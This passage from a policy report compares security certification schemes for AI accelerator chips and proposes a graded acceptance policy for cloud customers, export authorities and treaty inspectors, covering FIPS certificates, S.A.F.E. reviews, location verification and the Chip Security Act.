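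|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module, which can be a program, a chip or part of a chip | An accredited laboratory; a US-Canadian government program reviews its report | Levels 1 to 4 | Signs of tampering from Level 2; stronger protection at 3 and 4 | Web register and PDFs |
| Common Criteria, including EUCC | Whatever the vendor's security target describes | A licensed laboratory and a certification body | AVA_VAN.1 to 5; EUCC groups these into "substantial" and "high" | If the security target includes them | Web registers and PDFs |
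| PSA Certified | The root of trust in a chip for connected devices | A laboratory | Levels 1 to 4 | From Level 3 | Web list |
| SESIP | A chip or software platform for connected devices | The vendor at Level 1; a laboratory above that | Levels 1 to 5 | If the vendor claims resistance to them | Web lists and PDFs |
| GlobalPlatform TEE | A trusted execution environment | A laboratory | Pass or fail against a protection profile | Some; FIDO accepts the result for L3 but not L3+ | Web list |
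| OCP S.A.F.E. | A device's firmware, and its hardware at the widest scope | An approved review company | None | Only at Scope 3 | Signed short report |

A root of trust is the component that a chip's other security functions depend on. It typically holds the identity key and checks the first firmware to run.

Under FIPS 140-3, a laboratory tests the module and sends the documents to the government program with a signed letter recommending validation, as NIST's *Modules In Process* explains. The program then reviews the evidence and can send the laboratory questions.

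FIPS levels are more useful for judging encryption products than for judging a GPU in its owner's hands. Level 2 requires that tampering leave signs on the module, which helps an inspector who later examines the chip but doesn't stop the owner from opening it. When NIST introduced the standard, it had not approved any tests for attacks that measure a chip's power use or radiation. A FIPS level is therefore weak evidence that a chip resists an attack like EUCLEAK, and the FIPS versions of the YubiKey were vulnerable to it.

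FIPS results are only partly suited to automatic checking. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) is a signed PDF that lists each certificate's number, date, module and vendor. A verifier that needs the firmware version has to open the module's security policy, a separate document. Vendors used to write these policies by hand, which led to inconsistencies. After a pilot project in which atsec tested an AMD security processor, the validation program developed one tool for writing the policies and another for checking submissions automatically.

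EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025. Its "high" level covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. FIDO's L3 and L3+ both fall within this range, so a verifier would have to read the AVA_VAN grade on the certificate to distinguish them.

Deciding what to evaluate is the more serious difficulty. Two accelerator makers could each write a security target and pass at the same grade, even if one target covered the whole GPU and the other only its key storage. A shared protection profile would prevent this. Of the profiles FIDO accepts, 3S in SoC looks the most suitable, because it covers a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. It could cover an accelerator's root of trust, but not the thousands of processing units around it.

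PSA Certified starts with a questionnaire, as FIDO does at L1. At Level 2, a laboratory also attacks the product with software, and Level 3 adds physical attacks. GlobalPlatform's SESIP lets a product reuse its components' certificates, similar to FIDO's use of companion programs. Either scheme could grade the root of trust in an accelerator.

The attestation token that a PSA chip signs has an optional field for its PSA Certified reference, which a verifier can use to look up the certificate. NVIDIA's GPU token has no such field.

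GlobalPlatform's profile is a poorer match because it is written for a protected area beside an ordinary operating system on the same processor, while NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the whole GPU.

The Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program belongs to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data centers. Cloud companies used to hire their own experts to audit a supplier's firmware, and usually only the company that paid for the audit received the assurance. Microsoft and Google set up S.A.F.E. with OCP to standardize these audits. *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and accelerators among the devices the program is for, and none of the older schemes was designed around them.

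A S.A.F.E. review begins with a threat model, which describes the possible attackers and what they might try. The reviewer then issues a short report for publication. If the firmware later changes, the reviewer can examine just the changes. According to NCC Group, a security company that performs these reviews, devices don't pass or fail. A report shows that someone examined the firmware using a common method, so a vendor could have one even if serious problems remain unresolved.

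NCC Group describes S.A.F.E. as strictly a firmware framework, but reviewers also offer hardware testing. At Scope 3, IOActive (2026) examines components such as the root of trust and the storage for long-term secrets. It measures signals that could reveal keys and tries to make the chip malfunction. Ideally, it also reads the RTL, the code that describes the chip's circuits. The full report stays confidential, and a digitally signed short version goes to OCP and cloud providers.

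Of all these schemes, S.A.F.E. comes closest to the machine-readable result that a verifier needs. Its short report is a JSON file that lists the firmware's version, its hash and any open issues. A verifier could compare the hash with the vendor's reference values to check whether a reviewer had examined the firmware now running on a chip.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, not an evaluation scheme. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it through the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2022. A chip designer can build it into an accelerator, where it measures the first firmware to run and signs attestations. Since the circuit code and firmware are public, outsiders can look for mistakes without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

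Even a thorough review of Caliptra wouldn't cover a finished chip, because each maker adds its own fuses, source of randomness and connections to the rest of the chip, and could make mistakes in any of them. If several vendors used Caliptra, their roots of trust would be easier to compare, but one flaw in the shared design could affect them all, as a flaw in Infineon's library affected the authenticators that used it.

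### Which chips have a certificate

NVIDIA's H100 has FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an undated announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process. The laboratory atsec lists its own certificates in *Cryptographic Testing*, which gives a date of 28 July 2026 for number 5445 and 5 August for number 5461. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it validated the H100 around the end of July.

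The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, shows that the H100 went on the list of modules under test on 22 February 2024. Validation took about 29 months from that date, during which NVIDIA released the Blackwell generation.

NIST publishes one list of modules under test and another of modules whose test reports have reached the government program. The table combines both lists with the records from Corsec, atsec and sec-certs.

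| Product or component | What it is | Certificate or stage in 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Data center GPU | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | Corsec |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | Security engine, apparently for NVIDIA's Vera processor | In FIPS 140-3 review until at least 6 November; outcome unknown | sec-certs |
| AMD ASP coprocessor, "Genoa" and "Turin" | Security component of server processors that can host GPUs | FIPS 140 Level 1, both in 2025 | atsec |
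| AMD Versal ACAP | Configurable chip that can accelerate AI | Under FIPS 140-3 test since August 2025 | NIST |
| Rambus RT-660 and RT-130 | Root-of-trust blocks that chip designers can license | FIPS 140 Level 2, in 2024 and 2025 | atsec |
| NVIDIA DRIVE OS virtualization software | Software for vehicles | Common Criteria | sec-certs |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, Intel Gaudi, Huawei Ascend | Accelerators | Not named on either NIST list in late November | NIST |

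The last row doesn't show that these accelerators are uncertified. A product leaves both lists when it gets its certificate, and vendors can choose not to appear on them. NIST's *IUT List* of 28 November leaves out one of 226 modules under test, and its *Modules In Process List* of 23 November leaves out nine of 183. An accelerator's security component could also appear under a name that doesn't mention the accelerator. To settle the question for a particular chip, a buyer should ask its maker for a certificate number and also search the registers of PSA Certified, GlobalPlatform and the Common Criteria schemes.

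The public record on NVIDIA's Vera PSC (Platform Security Controller) module, an embedded security engine, became uncertain within weeks. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, the module entered review on 16 September and was still in review on 6 November. By 23 November, NIST no longer displayed it. The government program may have validated it, or it may be one of the nine hidden modules.

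sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* shows that NVIDIA has been through a Common Criteria evaluation, but the certificate isn't for a data center product. The record also lists no protection profile, so NVIDIA defined the scope in its own security target.

The H100's certificate is of limited use for Fleet Intelligence, which can't attest chips of that generation. The newer GPUs it can attest may have certificates that aren't on the two lists.

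Data center hardware can reach a high FIPS level. The atsec list includes IBM encryption cards at Level 4, the highest. But these cards are built to guard keys, and they are easier to enclose in a tamper-detecting cover than a large GPU that needs constant cooling.

### FIDO's companion method applied to an H100

Could a certification program accept the H100's FIPS certificate for the root of trust and evaluate only the rest, as FIDO does with certified chips at L3 and L3+?

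FIDO's current rules would not allow a program to rely on a FIPS 140-3 certificate, because the FIDO Alliance draft mentions FIPS 140-3 only as a possible future companion program. A certification program for AI accelerators would have to relax this rule or wait for vendors to get other certificates.

Suppose it accepts FIPS. The evaluation could then run as follows.

1. The program writes its security requirements for accelerators.
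2. NVIDIA draws a boundary around all the hardware and software that helps meet these requirements. Under FIDO's rule, any processor that runs this software also belongs inside.
3. The laboratory reads the FIPS security policy to find out which parts of the GPU and which firmware version the certificate covers.
4. It marks each requirement as covered, partially covered or not covered.
5. It evaluates whatever remains, and checks that the GPU uses the certified part correctly.

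Corsec's announcement names the whole GPU but doesn't describe the module's boundary. The table below assumes that the certificate covers the component holding the identity and attestation keys. If it doesn't, the second row should read "not covered".

| Requirement | FIPS certificate | What the laboratory would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU encrypts and signs with sound algorithms | Covered | Check that the GPU uses the validated functions |
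| Nobody can extract the identity and attestation keys | Partially covered | Measure the chip's signals, disturb its operation and open the package |
| Only approved firmware runs | Partially covered, for the module's own firmware | Review the other firmware and try to get around secure boot |
| Measurements are accurate and complete | Not covered | Change firmware and settings, and see whether the report changes |
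| Data in the GPU's memory stay confidential | Not covered | Try to read the memory from the host and from another customer's program |
| The link to the host processor is secure | Partially covered, for the algorithms | Analyse the protocol, including the command details that Gu and colleagues could read |
| Links between GPUs are secure | Not covered | Intercept and alter traffic on the connections and switches |
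| The host processor protects the virtual machine | Not covered | Find the processor's own certificates and test the combination |
| The location report is true | Not covered | Try to forge, delay or suppress the report |

The FIPS certificate provides little evidence about code outside the cryptographic module. A mistake in the firmware that manages memory could expose a customer's data without affecting any cryptographic function. A S.A.F.E. review could provide some of the missing evidence, but the program would have to set its own passing standard, such as having no serious issues left open.

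How secure a chip's memory is depends heavily on the attacker. In the FIDO draft's examples, a phone chip with its processor and memory in one package gets L2 by default and could reach L3 with an outside certificate. A chip that also encrypts its memory and checks it for changes could reach L3+. The H100 resembles the phone chip in having its processor and memory in one package. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the memory, and a certificate for key storage doesn't change that exclusion.

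A FIDO authenticator's boundary can't include computer networks or cloud services. This suits a security key, which works alone. For AI accelerators, the rule would exclude both the network connecting the servers that run a large model and the cloud service that collects location data. A certification program for accelerators would need to evaluate a server or cluster as a system, or limit its claims to a single GPU.

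AMD's Level 1 certificates for its Genoa and Turin host processors cover only a cryptographic coprocessor. They don't show that the processors isolate virtual machines properly, and researchers have found many of the flaws in that isolation.

A FIPS laboratory can confirm that a location report has a valid signature without checking whether the location is correct. If the owner of an H100 extracted its attestation key and ran an imitation near NVIDIA's measuring server, the imitation could answer quickly while the real GPU worked in another country. To evaluate the location feature, the laboratory has to treat the owner as an attacker with physical access, although FIPS Level 2 requires only that tampering leave evidence.

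A laboratory can follow all five steps of the companion method for an accelerator, but the method saves much less work than it does for a security key, where one certified chip can contain nearly everything that matters. The H100's certificate would let the laboratory skip the algorithm tests and some checks of key storage and firmware, but most of the evaluation would remain.

The method would be more useful if the program certified only that a GPU's attestations are genuine. The laboratory could then concentrate on the keys, secure boot and measurements, and leave aside customer data and the links between GPUs. The result would support a claim about the chip's identity and firmware, but not about the confidentiality of a model running on it.

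### What would make two results equivalent

A verifier can treat two vendors' certificates as equivalent only if the evaluations covered the same parts of the chip and the same types of attacker, were equally thorough, and produced results that hold for the same length of time.

The H100 and the Rambus RT-660 both have Level 2 certificates. If another company put the RT-660 into its accelerator, a simple table would show Level 2 for both that accelerator and the H100, even though the H100's certificate names a GPU and the RT-660's names a block that takes up a small part of a chip. A fair comparison would use the same boundary for both products, such as the root of trust and all firmware that runs before the first attestation.

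The vendor's name doesn't reliably identify the boundary either. NIST's lists include a "Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine" from Google and one from Intel. The two designs may be closely related, in which case the two companies' certificates are not independent evidence.

No table converts a FIPS level into an AVA_VAN grade. FIPS levels mainly prescribe protective features, while AVA_VAN grades describe the attacker a product withstood in testing. Even within FIDO, the same attack gets different labels on different scales, so the program would have to choose one scale for all accelerators to compare them against the same attacker.

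The scale would also need new weights when the attacker owns the data center. Smartcard evaluators give no points for an attack that uses fewer than ten samples, because cards are cheap. If a GPU costs $30,000, nine cost $270,000, which would deter most thieves. A company that already owns thousands of GPUs can spare nine, so a score of zero is about right for this attacker. Adding points for the price of the hardware would overstate how well the GPU resists its owner.

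To compare two evaluations, a verifier should know how long the testers worked, how many samples they had and whether they could read the firmware source and the RTL. FIDO allows 40 person-days of attacks on an L1+ authenticator, which would be enough for a fairly close look at a root of trust but only a superficial one at a whole GPU with its firmware and links. S.A.F.E. defines a common approach but has no pass mark, so a vendor that commissioned a deeper review could end up with more published issues than a competitor with worse firmware.

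To be comparable, evaluations of different vendors' chips need the same version rules. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver for confidential computing. It also states that once a Hopper system runs firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a laboratory had evaluated version 1.7.1, an operator who installed 1.8.0 would have no supported way to return to the evaluated version. If the operator stayed on 1.7.1 to keep the certificate, the GPU would miss later security fixes.

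One vendor's certificate might cover all minor updates while another's covers only a single version. The second certificate would look out of date sooner, even if both vendors wrote equally good firmware. An accelerator program should therefore set one rule for which updates need a new review and one deadline for completing it. S.A.F.E.'s follow-up reviews could serve as a model because they examine only the changes, whereas a process that takes 29 months, as the H100's did, can't keep up with firmware that changes several times a year.

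Certificates also expire under different rules. A FIPS 140-3 certificate normally stays active for five years. NIST had planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list in September 2026, but FIDO's May 2026 draft still lets laboratories reuse FIPS 140-2 results. A program that reuses outside evidence has to decide whether to accept expired certificates.

Suppose vendor A has a FIPS Level 2 certificate for its GPU, while vendor B has an AVA_VAN.4 certificate for its root of trust and a S.A.F.E. report on the rest of its firmware. B has better evidence that an owner can't extract the attestation key, and its customers know that an outside reviewer has read the firmware. A has evidence that its encryption functions follow US government rules, which a federal agency may need. If neither vendor's location reporting has been tested, a verifier that cares mainly about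 location can't use test results to choose between them, although B's stronger key protection would make a forged report less likely.

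## Building a graded acceptance policy for AI chips

A verifier has to decide what it wants to find out before it ranks the evidence from different vendors. A cloud customer wants to keep its model's weights secret from everyone else with access to the machines, and can rent elsewhere if the evidence looks weak. An export authority wants to know whether chips sold abroad are still where the licence allows, and the chips' owner may prefer to hide their location. An inspector under an agreement between states would want to know what a country's chips have computed and whether the country has declared all of them.

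Export authorities and inspectors depend on governance features, which are chip functions that let an outside party check or limit the chip's use. Location reporting is one example. The United States is close to passing a law on checking where exported chips are, while treaty verification is still mostly a research topic.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against AI chip smuggling. According to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, its sponsors introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

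Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips sent abroad. An earlier version allowed only 180 days for location verification, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted. The mechanism can be any of these:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States or another organization the Secretary considers reliable
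- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- another method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Act calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not signatures from a chip.

The Act lets the Secretary vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", depending on the risk of diversion. A buyer in one country might therefore need inspections while a buyer in another needs only a location check, even if both have the same chips. The Act doesn't grade vendors or mention FIDO.

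One provision would require an estimate similar to FIDO's attack potential rating. Two years after enactment, and annually for three more years, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. An export authority could use that estimate to compare vendors, because a cost per thousand chips is more useful against smugglers than a score for how hard it is to break one chip.

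The Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical hardware changes. For now, any grading under the Act would mostly have to work with chips vendors already make.

By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little, but Congress still had to pass the package.

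In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to check their licences before connecting.

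The export authority would have few people for this work. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Act to require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Such a small team would need an automatic way to decide which chips to inspect.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have graded things other than vendors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The scale measures whether a mechanism can be built yet, not whose version is the most secure. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes stronger assurance, verified by neutral third parties, for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

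Other proposals focus on how to design the check. The IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with cheap location checks and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers limits on how many accelerators an operator can connect together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and can sign claims about the chip's work. A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes the signing key if someone tries to open it. The design would ideally be open source and standardized, so a verifier would compare different vendors' versions of the same component.

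The closest precedent for borrowing from FIDO is an early draft of an attestation format, the Entity Attestation Token (Mandyam, 2021). Its `security-level` claim had four values: unrestricted, restricted, secure restricted and hardware. These resembled FIDO's key protection types, and a device had to meet FIDO's rules for restricted operating environments to report "secure restricted". But manufacturers would have graded their own devices, and the draft warned that the claim was no replacement for certification. The final standard (Lundblade, 2025) leaves the claim out.

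### A draft scheme

Suppose a certification body for accelerators adopts FIDO's method. For every chip, it evaluates the root of trust and all firmware that runs before the first attestation, so that certificates are comparable. It then defines three levels, each including the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the chip should stop | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer who rents the chip and runs programs on it | The certification body reviews design documents |
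| 2 | An administrator who controls the host computer and can install firmware | A laboratory reads the firmware's source code and attacks the chip through software |
| 3 | An owner who opens the package and can afford to destroy dozens of chips | The laboratory also attacks the hardware |

The evaluation always gets more thorough as the attacker gets stronger, so a verifier doesn't have to choose between better protection and better testing, as it does with FIDO's L1+ and L2.

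The body publishes a signed list like FIDO's metadata BLOB, with one entry for each chip model. An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Vendor A",
  "model": "A-900",
  "level": 3,
  "evaluatedParts": ["root_of_trust", "boot_firmware"],
  "firmware": [
    { "version": "4.2", "sha384": "9f3c..." }
  ],
  "components": ["RootCore 2.0", "SignLib 1.8"],
  "rootCertificates": ["MIIB..."],
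  "status": "CERTIFIED",
  "statusDate": "2026-10-20",
  "expires": "2028-10-20"
}
```

The firmware hash lets a verifier check that the laboratory examined the version now running on the chip. The component list addresses the problem that EUCLEAK exposed, because it shows which models share a library. If attackers could misuse the component names, the body could keep them private and use them only to find affected products.

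The scheme needs fewer status values than FIDO's twenty, but it adds one for suspension.

| Status | Meaning | What a verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| `CERTIFIED` | The certificate is valid for the listed firmware | Applies its normal rules |
| `UPDATE_REQUIRED` | The vendor has fixed a flaw | Accepts the old firmware until a published date |
| `UNDER_REVIEW` | The body is investigating a credible report of a flaw | Keeps the chips it has accepted but accepts no more |
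| `SUSPENDED` | The chip no longer meets its level | Treats the chip as uncertified |
| `REVOKED` | The body has withdrawn the certificate for good | Treats the chip as uncertified |

FIDO servers ignore unrecognized status values. A chip verifier should treat them as `UNDER_REVIEW`, or old software could miss a serious warning.

A website can refuse an authenticator, but a chip still exists after an export authority rejects its attestation. The rules therefore also have to specify what happens to the chip after a rejection.

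| Use | Minimum level | Other evidence | If a chip fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer runs an ordinary job | 1 | A recent attestation | The customer uses another machine |
| A customer loads secret model weights | 2 | An attestation from the host processor | The customer withholds the weights |
| An export authority checks location | 2 | A quick reply to a nearby server and a matching sales record | The authority orders a video or on-site inspection |
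| An inspector checks compliance with a treaty | 3 | Site visits and power records | The inspector demands an explanation and access to the chip |

Level 2 is enough to protect secret weights if the customer trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator. A customer who suspects the company itself would need Level 3.

Operators have little reason to cooperate without a stated consequence. NVIDIA, for example, has not disclosed any penalties for foreign neoclouds that fail to install Fleet Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

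### Testing the scheme on an invented fleet

Suppose an export authority audits a cloud company with 10,000 accelerators from four vendors. Vendor A, certified at Level 3, supplied 70% of the chips. Vendor B (Level 2) supplied 15%, Vendor C (Level 1) supplied 10%, and Vendor D (uncertified) supplied 5%. The table shows what share of the fleet the authority would accept under each rule, before and after the certification body suspends Vendor A.

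| Minimum | Vendors accepted before the suspension | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C and D | 100% | 100% |
| Level 1 | A, B and C | 95% | 25% |
| Level 2 | A and B | 85% | 15% |
| Level 3 | A | 70% | 0% |

Before the suspension, raising the minimum from Level 1 to Level 3 excludes another quarter of the fleet. Afterwards, even a Level 1 minimum excludes three-quarters of it. An authority that sets no minimum doesn't notice the suspension because it doesn't check the certificates.

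The body could limit the damage by suspending only the firmware versions that have the flaw. If the company has already updated 60% of A's chips, those 4,200 chips keep their certificate. The authority would then accept 67% of the fleet at Level 1, 57% at Level 2 and 42% at Level 3.

The authority also wouldn't have to inspect all 7,000 of A's chips to find out whether some are missing. If 1% were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The authority has to choose the serial numbers itself and give the company no time to move or relabel chips.

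Sampling doesn't help a customer who needs to protect secret weights. Seeing that a GPU is in the right building doesn't show whether an attacker can read its memory, so the customer has to move to B's chips or wait until A fixes the flaw.

### The owner may be the attacker

A data center's owner has far more time, and many more chips to practise on, than the attacker FIDO assumes at L3+.

The certification body could respond by giving no points for resources that an owner has plenty of. By the earlier estimate, an EUCLEAK-style attack by single experts scores 24 points on the smartcard scale, enough for FIDO's L3. Eight of these points are for time. Without them, the score is 16, the lowest that still counts as Basic, so the device would fail. Perhaps few accelerators would reach Level 3 under this rule, but those that did would offer better protection against their owners.

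Giving each chip its own key also helps, because a smuggler who wants to hide 1,000 GPUs has to extract 1,000 keys. The laboratory should therefore give special attention to how hard an attack is to repeat after it first succeeds.

This changed parameter works against a company, but a government can also hire as many experts and buy as much equipment as it needs, so almost any chip might fail against one. Ansari argues that verifiers should aim for evidence of tampering instead of perfect protection, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. For treaties, the scheme therefore also needs seals or tamper-detecting enclosures, and inspectors to check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats on-chip checks as only one of six layers of verification, because they face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

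### A protected key can sign a false report

A certification level shows how hard it is to steal a chip's key or change its firmware, but not whether the data the chip signs is true. If a GPU read its location from a setting on the host computer, the owner could enter a false location and the GPU would sign it, however well its key was protected.

Delay-based checks avoid this problem because they don't rely on the location the chip reports. The chip only has to prove its identity in a quick reply to a server at a known place, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the authority accepts replies within 10 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen would fail because its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

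The check still depends on protecting the key, and it is imprecise, since the 10-millisecond limit would accept a chip in Singapore. But the IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Usage reports are much further off. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its calculations, but they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware. Building tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough data centers would take another four years. Software can also recognize AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested this method against operators who disguise their work.

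An added component addresses false reports. The laboratory has to test each kind of report separately, along with the servers and software that produce it.

### Each chip needs an identity of its own

FIDO's shared attestation keys stop websites from recognizing individual devices, but an export authority needs to recognize individual chips. If 7,000 chips could all answer with the same certificate, the authority couldn't tell whether 7,000 responses came from that many chips or from just one.

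NVIDIA's GPUs already have individual keys, so the cryptography isn't an obstacle. But FIDO's model lacks a register of individual chips. The Chip Security Act would allow the Secretary to keep one that records each chip's location and current user. The authority could then also notice when chips fail to respond. If the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and 9,400 respond, the authority knows it has to ask about the other 600.

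The register of individual chips would reveal how much computing power each company has and where, which is commercially valuable information and could help someone plan an attack. The export authority should therefore keep the register confidential, and the certification body should publish only the list of models. The model list can stay much as it is in FIDO, but the register would have to be added.

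### Excluding a large vendor may be impractical

A company that stops accepting one brand of security key can buy its employees another. But replacing A's 7,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $210 million. It would also require B to deliver enough chips and the company's software to run on them. Everyone involved would know this, so the certification body might hesitate to suspend A, and A might feel less pressure to fix the flaw.

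The Chip Security Act addresses a similar problem. It would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions were met, but the Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A certification body could adopt a similar rule for exceptions, with a published reason and an end date for each.

The policy would need fewer exceptions if a lower level led to more checks instead of exclusion. In the fleet example, an export authority could respond to A's suspension by inspecting a sample of its chips each month and charging A for the visits. A would have a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and the cloud company could keep working. This approach suits export control better than confidential computing, where a customer who can't trust the chip has to withhold the data.

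### Rival states may not accept the same certifier

FIDO's member companies approve its security requirements by a supermajority vote. They include many vendors and relying parties, so no single device maker can easily set the rules. An alliance of AI chip makers would have far fewer vendors, and a vendor with 70% of the market might dominate it. An independent board that included cloud customers and public agencies could reduce that risk, and adding one might be enough for commercial buyers.

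A graded acceptance policy wouldn't be enough for a treaty between the United States and China, because a laboratory that sees only the design and a few samples can't prove that a vendor has made no extra certificates or hidden functions for its government. The Chip Security Act favours statements from companies with headquarters in the United States, and other governments may find those statements less convincing than Washington does. CSIS asked whether controls built into chips would preserve trust in US technology abroad or erode it.

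The best reply is for both sides to agree on the test method and for each to choose who applies it. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both examine the same chip, picked at random from a delivery, and each sign its own result. Each side's inspectors would rely on the laboratory their own government trusts. Open designs would make this easier because both laboratories could read the complete code. Each side would still want evidence that doesn't come from the other side's chips, such as site visits and power measurements. Treaties therefore need a different model, with several certifiers and no common authority above them.

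### Repairs need shorter deadlines

FIDO gives vendors from 90 to 365 days to act, depending on the flaw and the level. If each of A's 7,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 2.8 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 41 days. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". If a flaw hid the chips' activity, their owner could finish two training runs of that size within FIDO's shortest deadline.

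The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves the repair time to the final rule, which would have to allow a "reasonable" period. A certification body could set these deadlines:

- three days to publish `UNDER_REVIEW` after a credible report
- 14 days for the vendor to offer a temporary protection, such as switching off the affected function
- 30 days for corrected firmware, after which the status becomes `SUSPENDED`

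Shorter deadlines may be more realistic for accelerators than for security keys, because vendors can update GPU firmware in the field while Yubico can't repair a key it has sold. But a hurried update can interrupt a training run worth millions. A deadline doesn't help if the fault is in the silicon, so the body should then permanently lower the chip model's level.

Setting these deadlines would only mean changing a parameter, but they work only if verifiers see each status quickly. The body would therefore have to publish its investigations, which FIDO keeps confidential, and verifiers would have to download the list at least daily.

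### One overall grade or several

So far, each vendor has had one level, which covers its keys and firmware. Suppose laboratories also grade how well the chips protect customers' data and how far a verifier can trust the chips' reports.

| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and firmware | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Confidentiality of customer data | 3 | 1 | None | None |
| Location report | 1 | 2 | 1 | None |
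| Usage report | None | None | None | None |

If the overall grade were the lowest of the four, no vendor would get a grade, because none offers a tested usage report. A cloud customer would then have to reject A's chips over a function it doesn't need. If the overall grade were an average, with "None" counting as zero, A would get 1.75 and B 1.25. An export authority that preferred the higher average would choose A, although B has the better location report.

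With separate grades, each verifier can set minimums for the properties it cares about:

- A customer that requires Level 2 for keys and for confidentiality accepts A's chips, or 70% of the fleet.
- An export authority that requires Level 2 for keys and for location accepts B's chips, or 15%, and inspects a sample of the rest.
- An inspector that requires a tested usage report accepts none, and has to rely on other evidence.

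Separate grades also limit the effects of a suspension. If someone finds a flaw in A's location report, the body can suspend that grade alone, and the cloud customer can keep using A's chips.

The properties aren't fully independent. Anyone who steals a chip's key can forge its location report, so a Level 3 location grade would give little assurance on a chip whose keys are at Level 1. The body should never give a report a higher grade than it gives the keys that sign it.

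But a single grade has practical advantages. Legislators can put "Level 2" into a rule, buyers can put it into a contract, and administrators are less likely to misconfigure a policy that uses it. Grading four properties separately on a four-level scale would produce 256 combinations, and most login products don't even use FIDO's single scale.

The certification body could combine the two approaches by publishing named profiles. An "export audit" profile might require Level 2 for keys and location, while a "confidential workload" profile might require Level 2 for keys and confidentiality. An administrator would select a profile and see whether a chip meets it, and a specialist could still read the separate grades in the registry. The profiles would also make it harder for A to advertise its chips as "Level 3" to an export authority that needs a reliable location report.
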